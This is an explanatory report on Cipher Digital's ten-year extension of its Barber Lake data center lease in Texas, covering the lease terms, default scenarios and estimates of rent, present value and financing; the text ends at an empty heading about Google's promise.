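# Cipher Digital's 10-year extension of the Barber Lake data center lease

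## The companies, the site and how an AI data center is leased

Cipher Digital is a former bitcoin miner that now builds data centers and rents them out. On September 25, 2026, it announced that an unnamed "leading AI lab" had committed to lease its Barber Lake site in Texas for ten years after the current ten-year lease ends. Cipher Digital (2026) expects the extension to bring in about $5.2 billion, raising the site's total rent from $3.8 billion to over $9 billion. In the same agreements, the company accepted phased delivery of the building and took on the first $359.3 million of cost overruns.

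The current tenant is Fluidstack, which builds and runs large clusters of AI computers for other companies. Its contract, the Fluidstack lease, dates from September 2025 and covers the first ten years. The AI lab will then rent the building under its own contract, the follow-on lease. Google promised to cover $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 5.4% of Cipher.

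### From mining bitcoin to building for AI

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner of each round adds a block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and collects new coins. Miners all sell the same coin at the same price and use similar machines, so whether they make money depends largely on what they pay for electricity. Many of them, including Cipher, went to Texas for its plentiful, cheap power. At Odessa, the one mine it chose to keep, Cipher has a contract for electricity at about 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to MarketBeat.

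Even so, Cipher made a net loss every year from 2023 to 2025, while its annual mining revenue grew from $127 million to $224 million. The 2025 loss was $822 million, about half of it from items outside its operations. Cipher Digital (2026) published those results on February 24, 2026, along with its change of name from Cipher Mining and the sale of its 49% stakes in three smaller mines. The mining company Canaan paid about $40 million in stock for the stakes and some used machines.

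Cipher changed its name before it had moved most of its business away from mining. In the third quarter of 2026, mining brought in $20.8 million of the company's $26.7 million in revenue, according to Asianet Newsable. Mining revenue was down from $71.7 million a year earlier. The company recorded data center rent for the first time, at $5.9 million.

Cipher had land with a grid connection, which AI companies wanted. A large data center draws as much electricity as a small city, and a utility may need years to study the request, find the transformers and build a substation. For example, Amazon's cloud division approached the utility Entergy Mississippi in April 2023 and wanted power within about twenty months, but the wait for transformers was forty-eight months, according to the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). A miner with a live connection can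 offer a way around that wait. The Block's *Cipher Digital adds third AI lease, lines up $200 million credit facility* (2026) similarly concludes from Cipher's leases that the largest cloud companies seem to be locking in capacity early and that they value miners as providers of power.

Mining sheds are worth much less to them. AI chips need more cooling and a steadier power supply than mining machines, which can shut down when electricity is expensive, so a miner that switches to AI mostly has to build new facilities. When it announced the Fluidstack lease, Cipher Mining (2025) estimated that Barber Lake would cost $9 million to $11 million per megawatt (MW) available to the computers. The first 168 MW would therefore cost roughly $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, several times everything the company had earned from mining in the three years to 2025.

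Barber Lake is in Colorado City, a small town in West Texas. In September 2025, the site already had power, 587 acres around it and the potential for a 500 MW expansion. That November, Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, told investors that tenants' demand was surging and few sites could meet it, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *Q3 2025 Cipher Mining Inc Earnings Call*. Page had a commercial interest in saying so, but other miners have found tenants too. Core Scientific, which plans to stop mining bitcoin entirely by 2027, had contracts with two customers for 1,100 MW by November 2026, its managers reported in Benzinga's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

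### Colocation and neoclouds

A company with a powered site can put up a building, cool it, and let the customer bring the computers, an arrangement called colocation. If the company also buys the AI chips and sells time on them, it is a neocloud, the usual name for newer cloud companies that specialize in AI computing.

Page stressed in November 2026 that Cipher is "not a neo-cloud". He granted that selling access to chips offers "a larger headline revenue opportunity", but did not want the borrowing and risk that come with it. He said of that business, "Revenue visibility is lower, risk exposure is higher", and added that profit margins swing with interest rates and the market price of computing time. Cipher invests in the data center and leaves the chips and fitting-out to the tenant. In the Chinese version of the call, published in 金融界's *Cipher Mining(CIFR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Page described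 Cipher's business as finding undervalued land that has power and turning it into long contracts.

The gap in headline revenue is very wide. IREN, another company that started in bitcoin mining, owns both its buildings and its chips. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, its co-chief executive Daniel Roberts reported a five-year contract worth $22 million a year per megawatt of computers. The Fluidstack lease, as enlarged in November 2025, averages about $1.85 million a year per megawatt, roughly a twelfth as much. Much of the difference has to pay for the chips, which cost more than the building around them and lose their value far sooner. IREN had the customer prepay about 90% of the chips' cost under that contract. A neocloud without such terms has to borrow, and the interest can far exceed what the business earns. CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, took in $2,575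 million in one quarter of 2026 and lost $49 million on its operations before paying $640 million in interest, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of its accounts.

So Page's preference for being a landlord is easy to understand, but it protects Cipher less than it might seem to, because Fluidstack is itself a neocloud. It will install the computers at Barber Lake and depend on income from the customers who use them. Roberts described the typical neocloud as a company that leases someone else's data center and carries the liability on its own balance sheet. That liability is the rent it owes the landlord. Cipher's rent does not change with the price of computing time, but Fluidstack's ability to pay it may. Page addresses this risk by signing only with "creditworthy counterparties", and at Barber Lake much of that creditworthiness comes from Google's promise.

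### The lease of September 2025

Cipher's subsidiary for the site signed the lease with Fluidstack on September 24, 2025 and announced it the next day, exactly a year before the extension. Data center landlords and tenants measure a property in megawatts rather than square feet. Critical IT load is the power available to the computers, while gross capacity is all the power the site can draw, including power used for cooling or lost on the way. The first deal gave Fluidstack 168 MW of critical IT load and a maximum of 244 MW of gross capacity, which allowed nearly half a megawatt for cooling, losses and other uses per megawatt of computing.

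Rent for the first ten years came to about $3.0 billion. That is $1.8 million a year per megawatt of critical IT load, or $1.2 million a year per megawatt of gross capacity. Companies tend to quote whichever figure suits them, so a comparison of two landlords is useful only if it uses the same measure for both.

Cipher calls the $3.0 billion contracted revenue, meaning the total rent due over the term, with no discount for later payments. The contract is a modified gross lease, in which the landlord pays some of the running costs out of the rent. Cipher told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it has to supply power, environmental controls, physical security and other services. It expected to keep 80% to 85% of the rent as net operating income, the amount left after operating expenses, property taxes and insurance but before interest, income tax and depreciation.

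Fluidstack pays nothing on signing. It starts paying at rent commencement, when the lease term begins. Cipher originally expected to deliver the whole facility by September 2026. Under the amended lease, rent starts separately for each data hall, one of the large rooms that Cipher finishes and hands over in turn. According to *Cipher Digital Aktie*, an article on a German investors' site, two of Barber Lake's five halls are due in the last quarter of 2026 and the other three in the first quarter of 2027. If the halls are of similar size, each has a capacity of about 41 MW, and each month of delay to a hall postpones roughly $6 million of rent.

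The lease also has annual escalators, clauses that raise the rent by a set percentage each year. Cipher did not give the percentage in its September 2025 announcement, but its totals suggest roughly 3%. Fluidstack received two five-year extension options, and Cipher estimated that the contract would bring in about $7.0 billion if Fluidstack used both. The ten option years would therefore bring in about $4.0 billion, a third more than the first ten, and rent that rises 3% a year grows by about a third in a decade. At that rate, the first full year would bring in about $260 million and the tenth about $340 million.

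An extension option lets the tenant alone decide whether to renew the lease. If buildings like Barber Lake rent for much more in 2036 than the Fluidstack lease provides, Fluidstack would stay and keep the lower rent. If they rent for much less, or if nobody wants ten-year-old data halls, Fluidstack can leave, and Cipher would have to find another tenant. A landlord that includes option years in its headline figure is counting rent it will receive only if the tenant still likes the price. The $7.0 billion therefore deserved much less weight than the $3.0 billion, and a binding commitment for the second decade could be worth something to Cipher even at the same rent.

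### Fluidstack takes the whole site

Two months later, in November 2025, Fluidstack took the rest of the site's capacity. It added 39 MW of critical IT load for about $830 million over the first term, or about $2.0 billion with the options. That brought its total to 207 MW of critical IT load and 300 MW of gross capacity. (Odessa, confusingly, is also a site of about 207 MW.)

| Barber Lake | Critical IT load | Gross capacity | Rent, first ten years | Rent with both options |
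|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 168 MW | 244 MW | about $3.0 billion | about $7.0 billion |
| Added in November 2025 | 39 MW | 56 MW | about $0.83 billion | about $2.0 billion |
| Total | 207 MW | 300 MW | about $3.8 billion | about $9.0 billion |

Fluidstack agreed to pay an average of about $2.1 million a year for each added megawatt, nearly a fifth more than under the September deal. The totals alone don't show why, but rents may have been rising, or Fluidstack may have been willing to pay more to have the site to itself.

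Before the September 2026 agreements, Fluidstack could keep Barber Lake for twenty years at a total rent of about $9.0 billion (the bottom right figure). The agreements brought the contracted total to about $9.1 billion, also for twenty years. The rent that Cipher might collect hardly changed, but a tenant was now obliged to pay it for the second ten years, and that tenant was an AI lab instead of Fluidstack.

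These sums are very large for a company of Cipher's size. Even without the extension, Barber Lake's rent averages about $380 million a year, compared with the $224 million that all of Cipher's mines earned in 2025.

Cipher has leased two other campuses, both to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division. Black Pearl has 300 MW of gross capacity and a 15-year lease worth $5.5 billion. Amazon began paying rent there in August 2026, when Cipher handed over the first 18 MW. Stingray, which is still under construction, is smaller, with 70 MW of critical IT load according to The Energy Mag's *Cipher Digital secures 900 MW Texas site option and accelerates Black Pearl*.

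In *Cipher Shifts Toward HPC Leasing*, Chandak counts 700 MW of gross capacity and $16.6 billion of contracted revenue across the three campuses, or $28.4 billion if the tenants use every remaining option. Barber Lake, in Colorado City, has 43% of that capacity. The extension raised its share of contracted revenue from about a third to 55%, but no tenant there had begun to pay rent at the start of November 2026.

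## What was signed in September 2026 and how binding it is

When Cipher Digital (2026) announced the September 2026 deal, it distinguished the Fluidstack lease from the follow-on lease, which has a different tenant. Short accounts of the deal tend to treat the two leases as one. In 金融界's version of the November call, Page describes a new lease that adds ten years, and *Cipher Digital Aktie* names Fluidstack as the tenant of a 20-year lease.

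### The agreements and their parties

Cipher announced "a series of agreements" and described three. One amends the Fluidstack lease to provide for delivery and rent hall by hall. The lease is between Cipher Barber Lake LLC, the Cipher subsidiary that owns the site, and Fluidstack USA II Inc., a Delaware company in the Fluidstack group.

The AI lab also made a "binding commitment" to rent the building afterwards. Finally, Cipher, Fluidstack and the lab agreed how to share cost overruns. The tenants will repay their share over all twenty years, so the lab will pay some of it.

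Cipher wrote that a separate follow-on lease "will" govern the second decade, which leaves open whether the lab had already signed it or had only promised to. Its economic terms, presumably the rent, the escalators and the split of running costs, are to be "substantially consistent" with those of the Fluidstack lease. The terms on when the tenant may leave and whether it may sublet could differ, and "substantially" leaves some room even on price. Page wrote on X that the deal locks in today's peak rates for a lease starting in ten years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cipher Digital CEO Defends Barber Lake Lease Extension After Investor Questions Timing*. If so, the parties have probably settled the rent.

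Cipher did not mention Google in the announcement. A separate contract, Cipher, Fluidstack and Google's *Recognition Agreement* (2025), sets out Google's rights and obligations if Fluidstack defaults. When Fluidstack took more capacity in November 2025, the three companies revised that contract and raised the fee Google might owe, as Cipher Mining's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) records. They have not disclosed whether they revised it again in September 2026. Google's obligations probably continue either way, because under the original contract a change to the Fluidstack lease does not affect them.

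The first term runs roughly from late 2026 to late 2036, and the second from then to late 2046. The exact dates depend on wording that Cipher has not published. Under the November 2025 version of the lease, the ten years for the whole building started when the first phase began operating. The second phase was due four months later, so Fluidstack would have paid rent on it for about four months less than on the first. If the amended lease works the same way, it will end ten years after the first hall opens. If each hall has its own ten years, the last halls will become available in early 2037, and the lab will take over the building in stages.

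If Google still has equipment in the building when the Fluidstack lease expires, that lease continues for up to 120 days while Google removes it, which could delay the changeover.

### What "binding commitment" means

A binding commitment to lease is a contract in which a company promises to become a tenant later. If the company then refuses, the landlord can sue for its losses. Some other arrangements loosely called "deals" give the landlord stronger rights, and some give much weaker ones.

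| Arrangement | Who has a duty | What Cipher has disclosed for 2036 to 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Usually nobody, except on side matters such as confidentiality | None; Cipher calls the lab's promise binding |
| Extension option | The landlord, if the tenant chooses to stay | Fluidstack had two, of five years each |
| Binding commitment | Landlord and future tenant, to go ahead with a lease | Yes, from the AI lab |
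| Signed lease | Landlord and tenant, on all the terms | A separate lease "will" apply; no announcement that the lab has signed it |
| Guarantee | A third party, if the tenant does not pay | None |

Cipher had good reason to choose the word "binding" carefully. US securities law gives companies some protection when forecasts such as the $5.2 billion turn out wrong, but the existence of a binding commitment is a present fact, and investors could sue if Cipher had misstated it. The lab's part in the cost-sharing agreement also suggests that it has done much more than express interest.

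It is harder to tell how firmly the lab is committed. Some preliminary contracts settle every important term and leave only the paperwork, and a court can enforce them against either side. Others only require the parties to negotiate the remaining terms in good faith, so either can walk away if they do that and still can't agree. New York courts recognize both types. New York law governs the recognition agreement, but Cipher has not disclosed which state's law governs the lab's commitment. Cipher probably has the stronger type of contract, because it counts the lab's entire rent as contracted revenue, which makes little sense unless the main terms are settled. Nobody outside the deal can confirm this without seeing the contract.

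The lab may also have a commercial reason to keep its word. Page told investors that the most valuable part of the deal was the direct relationship with the lab, for which Cipher hopes to develop several more data centers. If the lab wants them, it would be reluctant to break its promise on Barber Lake. But Cipher might also be reluctant to sue a customer it hopes to sign again.

### Fluidstack's right to stay and the lab's duty to come

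The original lease gave Fluidstack two extension options. Fluidstack could leave in 2036 or 2041, but Cipher had to keep the building available until 2046 if Fluidstack wanted it. The new extension commits both the lab and Cipher to the lease for the whole decade.

Cipher has not said what became of Fluidstack's options to stay from 2036 to 2046. Fluidstack almost certainly gave them up in the amendment, or at least agreed not to use them, since it could hardly keep them if Cipher has promised the same halls to someone else. The announcement places the lab's term after "the conclusion" of the Fluidstack lease, which could in theory mean after any extensions. But then the lab might not arrive until 2046, and Cipher could not truthfully say that it had extended the contracted duration from 10 years to 20. What Fluidstack received in return for the options is undisclosed.

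Google may also have lost a potential right to extend the lease. Under the recognition agreement, it would get any extension options if it took over the Fluidstack lease. Without those options, Google could count on the building only until 2036. Cipher has not said whether Google agreed to the change.

A new option may have replaced the old ones. *Cipher Digital Aktie*, drawing on Cipher's quarterly update and report of November 2, describes the Barber Lake term as 20 years plus a ten-year option. Cipher's totals are consistent with such an option. The remaining options at its three leased campuses are worth $11.8 billion, the difference between its totals of $16.6 billion and $28.4 billion. A third decade at Barber Lake would account for about $7 billion of that if the rent kept rising by roughly 3% a year.

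This check shows only that the numbers fit. The two Amazon campuses together have about $7.5 billion of contracted revenue. If both leases last 15 years and have similar escalators, another 15 optional years would bring in about $11.7 billion, which would explain almost all of the difference without any option at Barber Lake.

If the option exists, the lab probably holds it, since the lab will be the tenant in 2046. Two five-year options copied from Fluidstack's original lease would add up to exactly ten years. But the German article names only Fluidstack as tenant, so the reported option may just be Fluidstack's old ones added to the new 20-year total. Either way, the $9.1 billion does not include a third decade.

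### If Fluidstack defaults

Suppose that Fluidstack stops paying rent in early 2032, during its sixth year. The recognition agreement covers this case in detail:

1. Cipher notifies Google, which can pay the missing rent itself. It has 15 days to say that it will, and then 30 days from a correct invoice to pay.
2. If Google does not step in, the two companies have 90 days to agree on a new tenant.
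3. If they cannot agree on one, Google owes the rent for those 90 days, possibly at a discount. It then has 30 days to check that Fluidstack really has defaulted and to respond.
4. In the sixth year, Google has to take over the lease, as long as the computers in the building can draw at least half of an agreed amount of power.

If Fluidstack has missed rent but is not insolvent, Google can also cover the unpaid rent and put off the decision.

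After the first six years, Google can instead let Cipher end the lease and pay Cipher a termination fee. It can also do this earlier if the building is less than half equipped. In return for the fee, Google would receive a stake in the subsidiary that owns Barber Lake, equal to the fee divided by the total cost of the site. A default in early 2032 would therefore probably give Cipher a much stronger tenant. If the default came a year later, Cipher could be left with the fee, an empty building and Google as a co-owner.

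Even the better outcome, in which Google becomes the tenant, is hard to value because Cipher has withheld the details of the modified rent Google would pay and its right to leave early. Cipher has also withheld the schedule of termination fees and the Fluidstack lease itself.

It is also unclear what a default would mean for the lab. If Google took over the lease and stayed, the lab would presumably still move in after the first ten years. If the lease ended in 2033, the lab might have to move in three years early, because its term follows the "conclusion" of the Fluidstack lease. That would protect Cipher well. But the lab's term might still start in 2036, and Cipher would then need a tenant for the three years in between. Few companies would want to fill a building with expensive computers and remove them three years later.

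The recognition agreement ends when the Fluidstack lease expires, just before the lab's 10-year term begins, so Google's promise does not cover the lab's own rent.

### If the lab fails or changes hands

Cipher has published no terms for either case. Fluidstack signed its lease through a US subsidiary, and the lab may also have made its commitment through a subsidiary. If so, Cipher might have a claim only against that subsidiary, unless the parent company also gave a guarantee. Cipher also has not said whether it holds a deposit or a bank's letter of credit.

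If the lab went bankrupt in the United States, it could ask the court to let it drop the lease. Bankruptcy law also limits a landlord's claim for lost future rent to about eighteen months' rent when a lease has ten years left, so a $5.2 billion commitment could shrink to a claim of well under $1 billion. Creditors without collateral often recover only part of what they claim. But Cipher would still have the building, and if the lab failed in 2029, Cipher would have seven years to find a replacement tenant.

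A takeover could be good for Cipher, because a buyer that acquires the lab's shares normally gets its contracts too, and a large technology company would probably be a safer tenant than the lab alone. But a buyer could instead take the lab's staff and models and leave the lease commitment with a company that has little money. Landlords often guard against this by requiring their consent to a change of control or a large sale of assets. Cipher has not disclosed whether it has such a right.

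### If the halls are late

If each hall has its own ten-year term, delivering a hall late only postpones Cipher's rent. If the whole lease ends on one date, as under the November 2025 version, Cipher never collects Fluidstack's rent on that hall for the months of delay.

A long delay could matter more, because construction leases commonly include penalties for lateness and a final date after which the tenant may cancel. Cipher has not said whether the amended lease includes either, or whether the lab could also withdraw if Fluidstack canceled. Cipher described the amendment as "coupled with" the lab's commitment, so one may depend on the other. In September 2026, Cipher said it was on track to meet the revised schedule.

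### If the lab wants to sublet

By 2036, the lab may need less space in West Texas than it expected. Fluidstack's business is serving other companies, so its lease must let them use the building in some form. If Google took over that lease, the recognition agreement would require it to offer Fluidstack's largest customers up to twelve more months' use of the building on reasonable terms. The lab may not have the same freedom to let others use the building, because Cipher has promised only that the two leases will have similar economic terms.

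Subletting would probably do Cipher little harm, because a tenant that sublets normally still owes the full rent. An assignment would be riskier for Cipher, because another company would take over the lease and Cipher might have to release the original tenant. Under the recognition agreement, Cipher, Fluidstack and Google each need the other two's consent to assign the contract, and none of them may refuse unreasonably. A similar clause in the follow-on lease would let Cipher reject a new tenant that was unlikely to be able to pay.

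## What $5.2 billion of contracted revenue means

Asianet Newsable reported that Cipher has $16.6 billion of contracted revenue but earned only $5.9 million in data center rent in the third quarter of 2026. The $16.6 billion is the total rent that tenants will owe into the 2040s, while the $5.9 million is a few weeks' rent on the first space at Black Pearl. The lab won't start paying the $5.2 billion for the Barber Lake extension until about 2036.

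### Contracted, recognized and received

A dollar of rent due in 2046 counts as much toward contracted revenue as a dollar due tomorrow. US accounting rules don't define the term, so each company chooses what to include.

Recognized revenue is the rent that the landlord's accounts assign to a particular quarter or year, starting when the tenant gets the use of the building. It can differ from the cash received. When rent rises by a fixed percentage each year, US rules normally require the landlord to spread the total evenly over the lease. The Fluidstack lease would then add about $383 million a year to Cipher's reported revenue, though Fluidstack would pay about $334 million in the first full year and about $436 million in the tenth. Cipher would report almost $50 million more than it collected in the first full year, and less than it collected towards the end of the lease.

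Present value reduces each payment according to how long the landlord has to wait for it and how uncertain it is. For the lab's ten years, these measures and net operating income give very different figures:

| Measure | What it counts | The lab's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | All the rent due, with no discount | about $5.2 billion |
| Recognized revenue | Rent assigned to each year in the accounts | none until about 2036, then about $520 million a year |
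| Cash received | Rent paid each year | about $449 million in the first year, about $586 million in the last |
| Net operating income | Rent less running costs | about $4.2 billion to $4.5 billion in total |
| Present value | What the rent is worth today | about $1.2 billion at a 10% discount rate |

Only the $5.2 billion is Cipher's own figure. The others are estimates from the totals and profit margins that it has published.

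### Where the $5.2 billion comes from

Cipher did not show how it calculated the $5.2 billion, but its 2025 announcements give nearly the same number. Fluidstack's option years were worth about $4.0 billion on the original 168 MW. Cipher's figures for the 39 MW added in November imply another $1.17 billion, for a total of about $5.17 billion.

The lab will owe almost exactly what Fluidstack would have paid if it had stayed, as expected from two leases with similar economic terms. This is a good result for Cipher, because a tenant that gives up the option to leave would usually want a lower rent in return. The lab does not seem to have received a discount for committing ten years ahead, though it may have received something else, such as changes to the building or a favorable split of the construction costs.

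The extension also explains all the recent growth in Cipher's contracted revenue. In June 2026, the company's managers put the total at roughly $11.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. Adding $5.2 billion gives the $16.6 billion that Cipher reported in November. The total rose by 46% because Cipher leased the same building for longer. It leased out no additional megawatts, so the increase doesn't mean that Cipher is filling more buildings, as investors often assume when a landlord's contracted revenue grows.

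### The escalator and the rent for each year

Comparing the two ten-year totals for the whole site gives a closer estimate of the rent escalator than the original lease did. If rent rises by the same percentage every year, each year's rent in the second decade is the rent from ten years earlier multiplied by a fixed factor, and the decade totals differ by that same factor. Dividing $5.2 billion by $3.83 billion gives a factor of about 1.36, which is equivalent to an increase of 3.1% a year for ten years.

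Since Cipher rounded its totals, the true escalator could be between about 2.9% and 3.4%. A flat 3% is the most likely, because it fits the totals and landlords tend to choose round numbers. This assumes that the lab's first rent is one 3% increase above Fluidstack's last, and that both leases have the same escalator.

The totals for the added 39 MW on their own imply a higher escalator of 3.5%, partly because the first "decade" for that capacity was about four months short under the November 2025 version of the lease, which makes the second look larger by comparison. Rounding can explain the remaining difference.

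With a 3% escalator, ten years of rent add up to 11.46 times the first year's rent. Dividing $3.83 billion by 11.46 gives a first-year rent of about $334 million for the whole site, and the other years follow from that:

| Lease year | Rent for the site | Rent per MW of critical IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (Fluidstack) | $334 million | $1.61 million |
| Year 10 (Fluidstack) | $436 million | $2.11 million |
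| Year 11 (the lab) | $449 million | $2.17 million |
| Year 20 (the lab) | $586 million | $2.83 million |
| Average, years 1 to 10 | $383 million | $1.85 million |
| Average, years 11 to 20 | $520 million | $2.51 million |

Per megawatt of gross capacity, revenue averages $1.28 million a year in the first decade and $1.73 million in the second. No calendar year will match the table exactly, because the halls open at different times. At exactly 3%, the second decade comes to $5.15 billion instead of $5.2 billion, a difference that could come from rounding.

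These estimates use the totals in Cipher's press releases. The company also gave the Securities and Exchange Commission what it called illustrative financial information about Barber Lake on November 4, 2025, and again on November 20, after the lease had grown. Cipher Mining's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the company "furnished" this information instead of filing it, which shields it from one form of legal liability for errors. Both versions predate the hall-by-hall schedule and the lab's commitment.

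The lab's average rent per megawatt is 36% higher than Fluidstack's because of ten more years of increases, not because Cipher negotiated a higher price. Whether the lab pays more in real terms depends on inflation. If inflation is 3% a year, its first-year rent of $449 million will be worth $334 million in today's money, about the same as Fluidstack's first-year rent. At 2% inflation it would be worth $368 million, a tenth more than Fluidstack's, and at 4% it would be worth $303 million.

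If the lab paid the same rents as Fluidstack, year for year, Cipher would receive $3.83 billion. Further increases add about $1.4 billion, roughly a quarter of the $5.2 billion total. One investor on X attributed most of the total to built-in escalators, according to Asianet Newsable. That overstates their effect, but the investor was right that none of the total seems to come from a higher underlying price.

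### What the second decade is worth today

A dollar that arrives in 2040 is worth less than a dollar now, because the landlord can't invest it in the meantime and may never receive it. To calculate present value, an investor picks an annual discount rate, r, and divides the rent due at the end of year t by (1 + r)^t. At 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today, and $100 due in twenty years is worth about $15.

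The table below applies this to both leases. It assumes that:

- the calculation starts in late 2026 and all the halls open at once;
- the lab moves in exactly ten years later, with no gap;
- rent starts at $334 million and rises by 3% a year throughout;
- each year's rent arrives in one payment at the end of the year;
- Cipher has no running costs, interest or taxes to pay.

| Discount rate | Fluidstack's rent, years 1 to 10 | The lab's rent, years 11 to 20 | The lab's rent with a 20% chance of receiving nothing |
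|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2.52 billion | $1.57 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 10% | $2.30 billion | $1.19 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 12% | $2.11 billion | $0.91 billion | $0.73 billion |

Discounted at 10% a year, the lab's $5.2 billion is worth about $1.2 billion today. That is about half the present value of Fluidstack's rent, even though the lab will pay a third more. If the rent arrived monthly instead of at the end of each year, all these present values would be about 4% to 6% higher.

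No single discount rate is correct, and the choice matters a great deal over such a long period. The interest lenders charge is one guide. To build Barber Lake, Cipher sold notes (a form of bond) that pay 7.125% interest. The credit rating agency Fitch rated them BB-, below investment grade, mainly because of the tight construction schedule, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). The noteholders have first claim on the site and should be repaid in 2030. The lab's rent comes much later, and Google's promise doesn't cover it. An investor would have little reason to discount the rent at less than 8% without knowing that the lab, or someone behind it, has very strong credit.

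*Leases*, a note to Cipher's 2025 accounts, gives a similar range of discount rates for property the company itself rents. They average 8.0% on ordinary operating leases and 11.0% on finance leases, which are closer to buying the property on credit. Those rates reflect Cipher's credit rather than the lab's, so they are only a rough guide. If the lab turned out to be as creditworthy as the largest technology companies, 6% might be reasonable, and its rent would be worth about $2.1 billion.

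The last column of the table assumes an 80% chance that the lab pays everything and a 20% chance that it pays nothing, which reduces each value by a fifth. At a 10% discount rate, this has about the same effect as raising the rate to 11.7%. The delay in payment alone removes over three quarters of the headline figure, much more than this risk does.

A 12% discount rate already includes some allowance for tenants that don't pay, so also taking off 20% for the chance of default would count part of that risk twice. Assuming a total loss is also harsh, because Cipher would keep the building. If it could find another tenant at half the rent, the 20% risk would reduce the value by only a tenth, to about $1.07 billion at the 10% rate.

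Cipher probably gained less than $1.2 billion by signing, because without the lab it would still have owned Barber Lake in 2036, and Fluidstack or another company might have paid as much. Suppose that Cipher had a 70% chance of collecting this rent before the deal and has a 90% chance now, and that it would otherwise collect nothing. The deal then increased the value of the second decade by 20% of $1.19 billion, or about $240 million. These chances are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of a higher rent in 2036, which Cipher gave up. But the gain from signing is probably much closer to $240 million than to $5.2 billion.

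### Running costs

Cipher expected to keep 80% to 85% of the rent on the first 168 MW as net operating income, and 85% to 90% on the 39 MW added later. The average for the whole site, weighted by rent, is about 81% to 86%. If the same margins apply to the lab's lease, $5.2 billion of rent would produce roughly $4.2 billion to $4.5 billion of net operating income.

Those margins probably exclude most of the electricity bill. They imply running costs of about $53 million to $73 million a year in the first decade. If Barber Lake drew its full 300 MW all year, that would cover electricity at only 2.0 to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with nothing left for staff, security, insurance or property taxes. Even Cipher's unusually cheap contract at Odessa costs about 2.8 cents. The tenant therefore almost certainly pays for most of its electricity on top of the rent, which protects Cipher if power prices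 rise.

Other costs could still reduce the margin. The rent rises by about 3% a year, whatever happens to wages, insurance or property taxes. If running costs start at 16% of the rent and grow by 5% a year, they will reach about 23% of the rent by year 20. Cipher may also face extra costs under the Fluidstack lease if it fails to provide the power, cooling or other services it promised.

Cipher's *Earnings Call Transcript* from earlier in 2026 forecast that the company's three leased campuses would together earn an average of about $787 million a year in net operating income, and Cipher has since raised that forecast to about $793 million. Barber Lake would provide roughly $310 million to $330 million of that, or about two fifths, during Fluidstack's ten years. The forecast is a better guide than $16.6 billion to what the leases might earn in a typical year, but it assumes the buildings are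 finished and fully leased, and Cipher has to pay its lenders out of that income.

### Interest

Cipher borrowed $1.733 billion for Barber Lake by selling two batches of the 7.125% notes in November 2025, according to *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Cipher on the sale. Interest on the notes is about $123 million a year. The site might produce $270 million to $290 million of net operating income in its first full year, which would leave about $150 million to $165 million after interest, before tax and any repayment of the debt.

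Meanwhile, Cipher is paying interest on several unfinished buildings. Its interest expense reached $59.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.3 million a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Cipher Digital Stock Jumps 18% as AI Data Center Rebound Gains Steam*. That was ten times its data center rent. The company's operating loss, which excludes interest, was $71.9 million. Once all five halls are open, Cipher should collect about $84 million in rent each quarter from Barber Lake alone.

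The lab's commitment may help with the debt well before the lab pays any rent. The notes fall due in 2030, and Cipher will probably have to borrow again to repay much of them. A new lender will then see about sixteen more years of committed rent, instead of about six with only the Fluidstack lease. That could let Cipher borrow for longer or at a lower rate. If it lowered the interest rate on $1.733 billion by one percentage point, Cipher would save about $17 million a year. How much the commitment helps will depend on whether the lender thinks the lab can pay.

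Shareholders receive only what remains after Cipher pays its lenders. After the third-quarter results, the stock market valued Cipher's shares at about $3 billion, International Business Times reported. That is less than a fifth of the company's contracted revenue. The buildings still have to earn enough to cover their running costs and repay billions of dollars of debt, so the gap doesn't prove that the shares are cheap.

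### Refitting the building in 2036

When the lab moves in, the building will be about ten years old. Fluidstack will presumably remove its computers, and the lab will install machines several generations newer, which may need more power in each rack or a different kind of cooling. Some of the building's equipment will also be wearing out. Backup batteries often need replacing within ten to fifteen years, and pumps and cooling units need major repairs.

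Neither contracted revenue nor net operating income accounts for depreciation, changes in the buildings' value or the capital spending needed to keep them working. Cipher Mining warned in its September 2025 announcement that its profit margin leaves these out and that all of them have a "real economic effect".

Cipher has not disclosed who would pay for a refit. If Cipher paid, and the work cost a fifth of the original price of roughly $10 million per megawatt, the bill for the whole site would be about $410 million, nearly as much as the lab's first-year rent. Discounted at 10%, that would reduce the present value of the second decade by about $160 million, or 13%. The work could also delay the lab's rent, and each month that the whole building stood empty in late 2036 would cost Cipher about $37 million.

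## Who guarantees the first ten years of rent

Cipher has to build Barber Lake before Fluidstack owes any rent. Cipher originally estimated that the whole site would cost about $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion, and it borrowed $1.733 billion toward it. The lenders are relying on the rent to repay them. If Fluidstack failed, they would have a claim on a specialized building in a small West Texas town, and somebody would have to find another tenant for it.

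Fluidstack is a startup that depends on continued payments from its own customers. Few lenders would advance so much on its promise alone, at least at an affordable interest rate. A backstop reassures them because a financially much stronger company promises to cover the tenant's obligations up to a limit. When Cipher Mining announced the Fluidstack lease, it said Google was providing its backstop "to support project-related debt financing".

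Barber Lake was the second such deal that Google and Fluidstack had made in two months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025). Two days later, Google signed a recognition agreement for another Fluidstack site, in Hale County, Texas, as TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) shows. (TeraWulf is another bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centers.) Weiss (2025), in *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner*, attributed this to large technology companies turning to miners for computing capacity. The Barber Lake contract fits that explanation because it records that Google wanted the option to take over the lease, which can give it a building with power already connected if Fluidstack fails.

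### What Google promised

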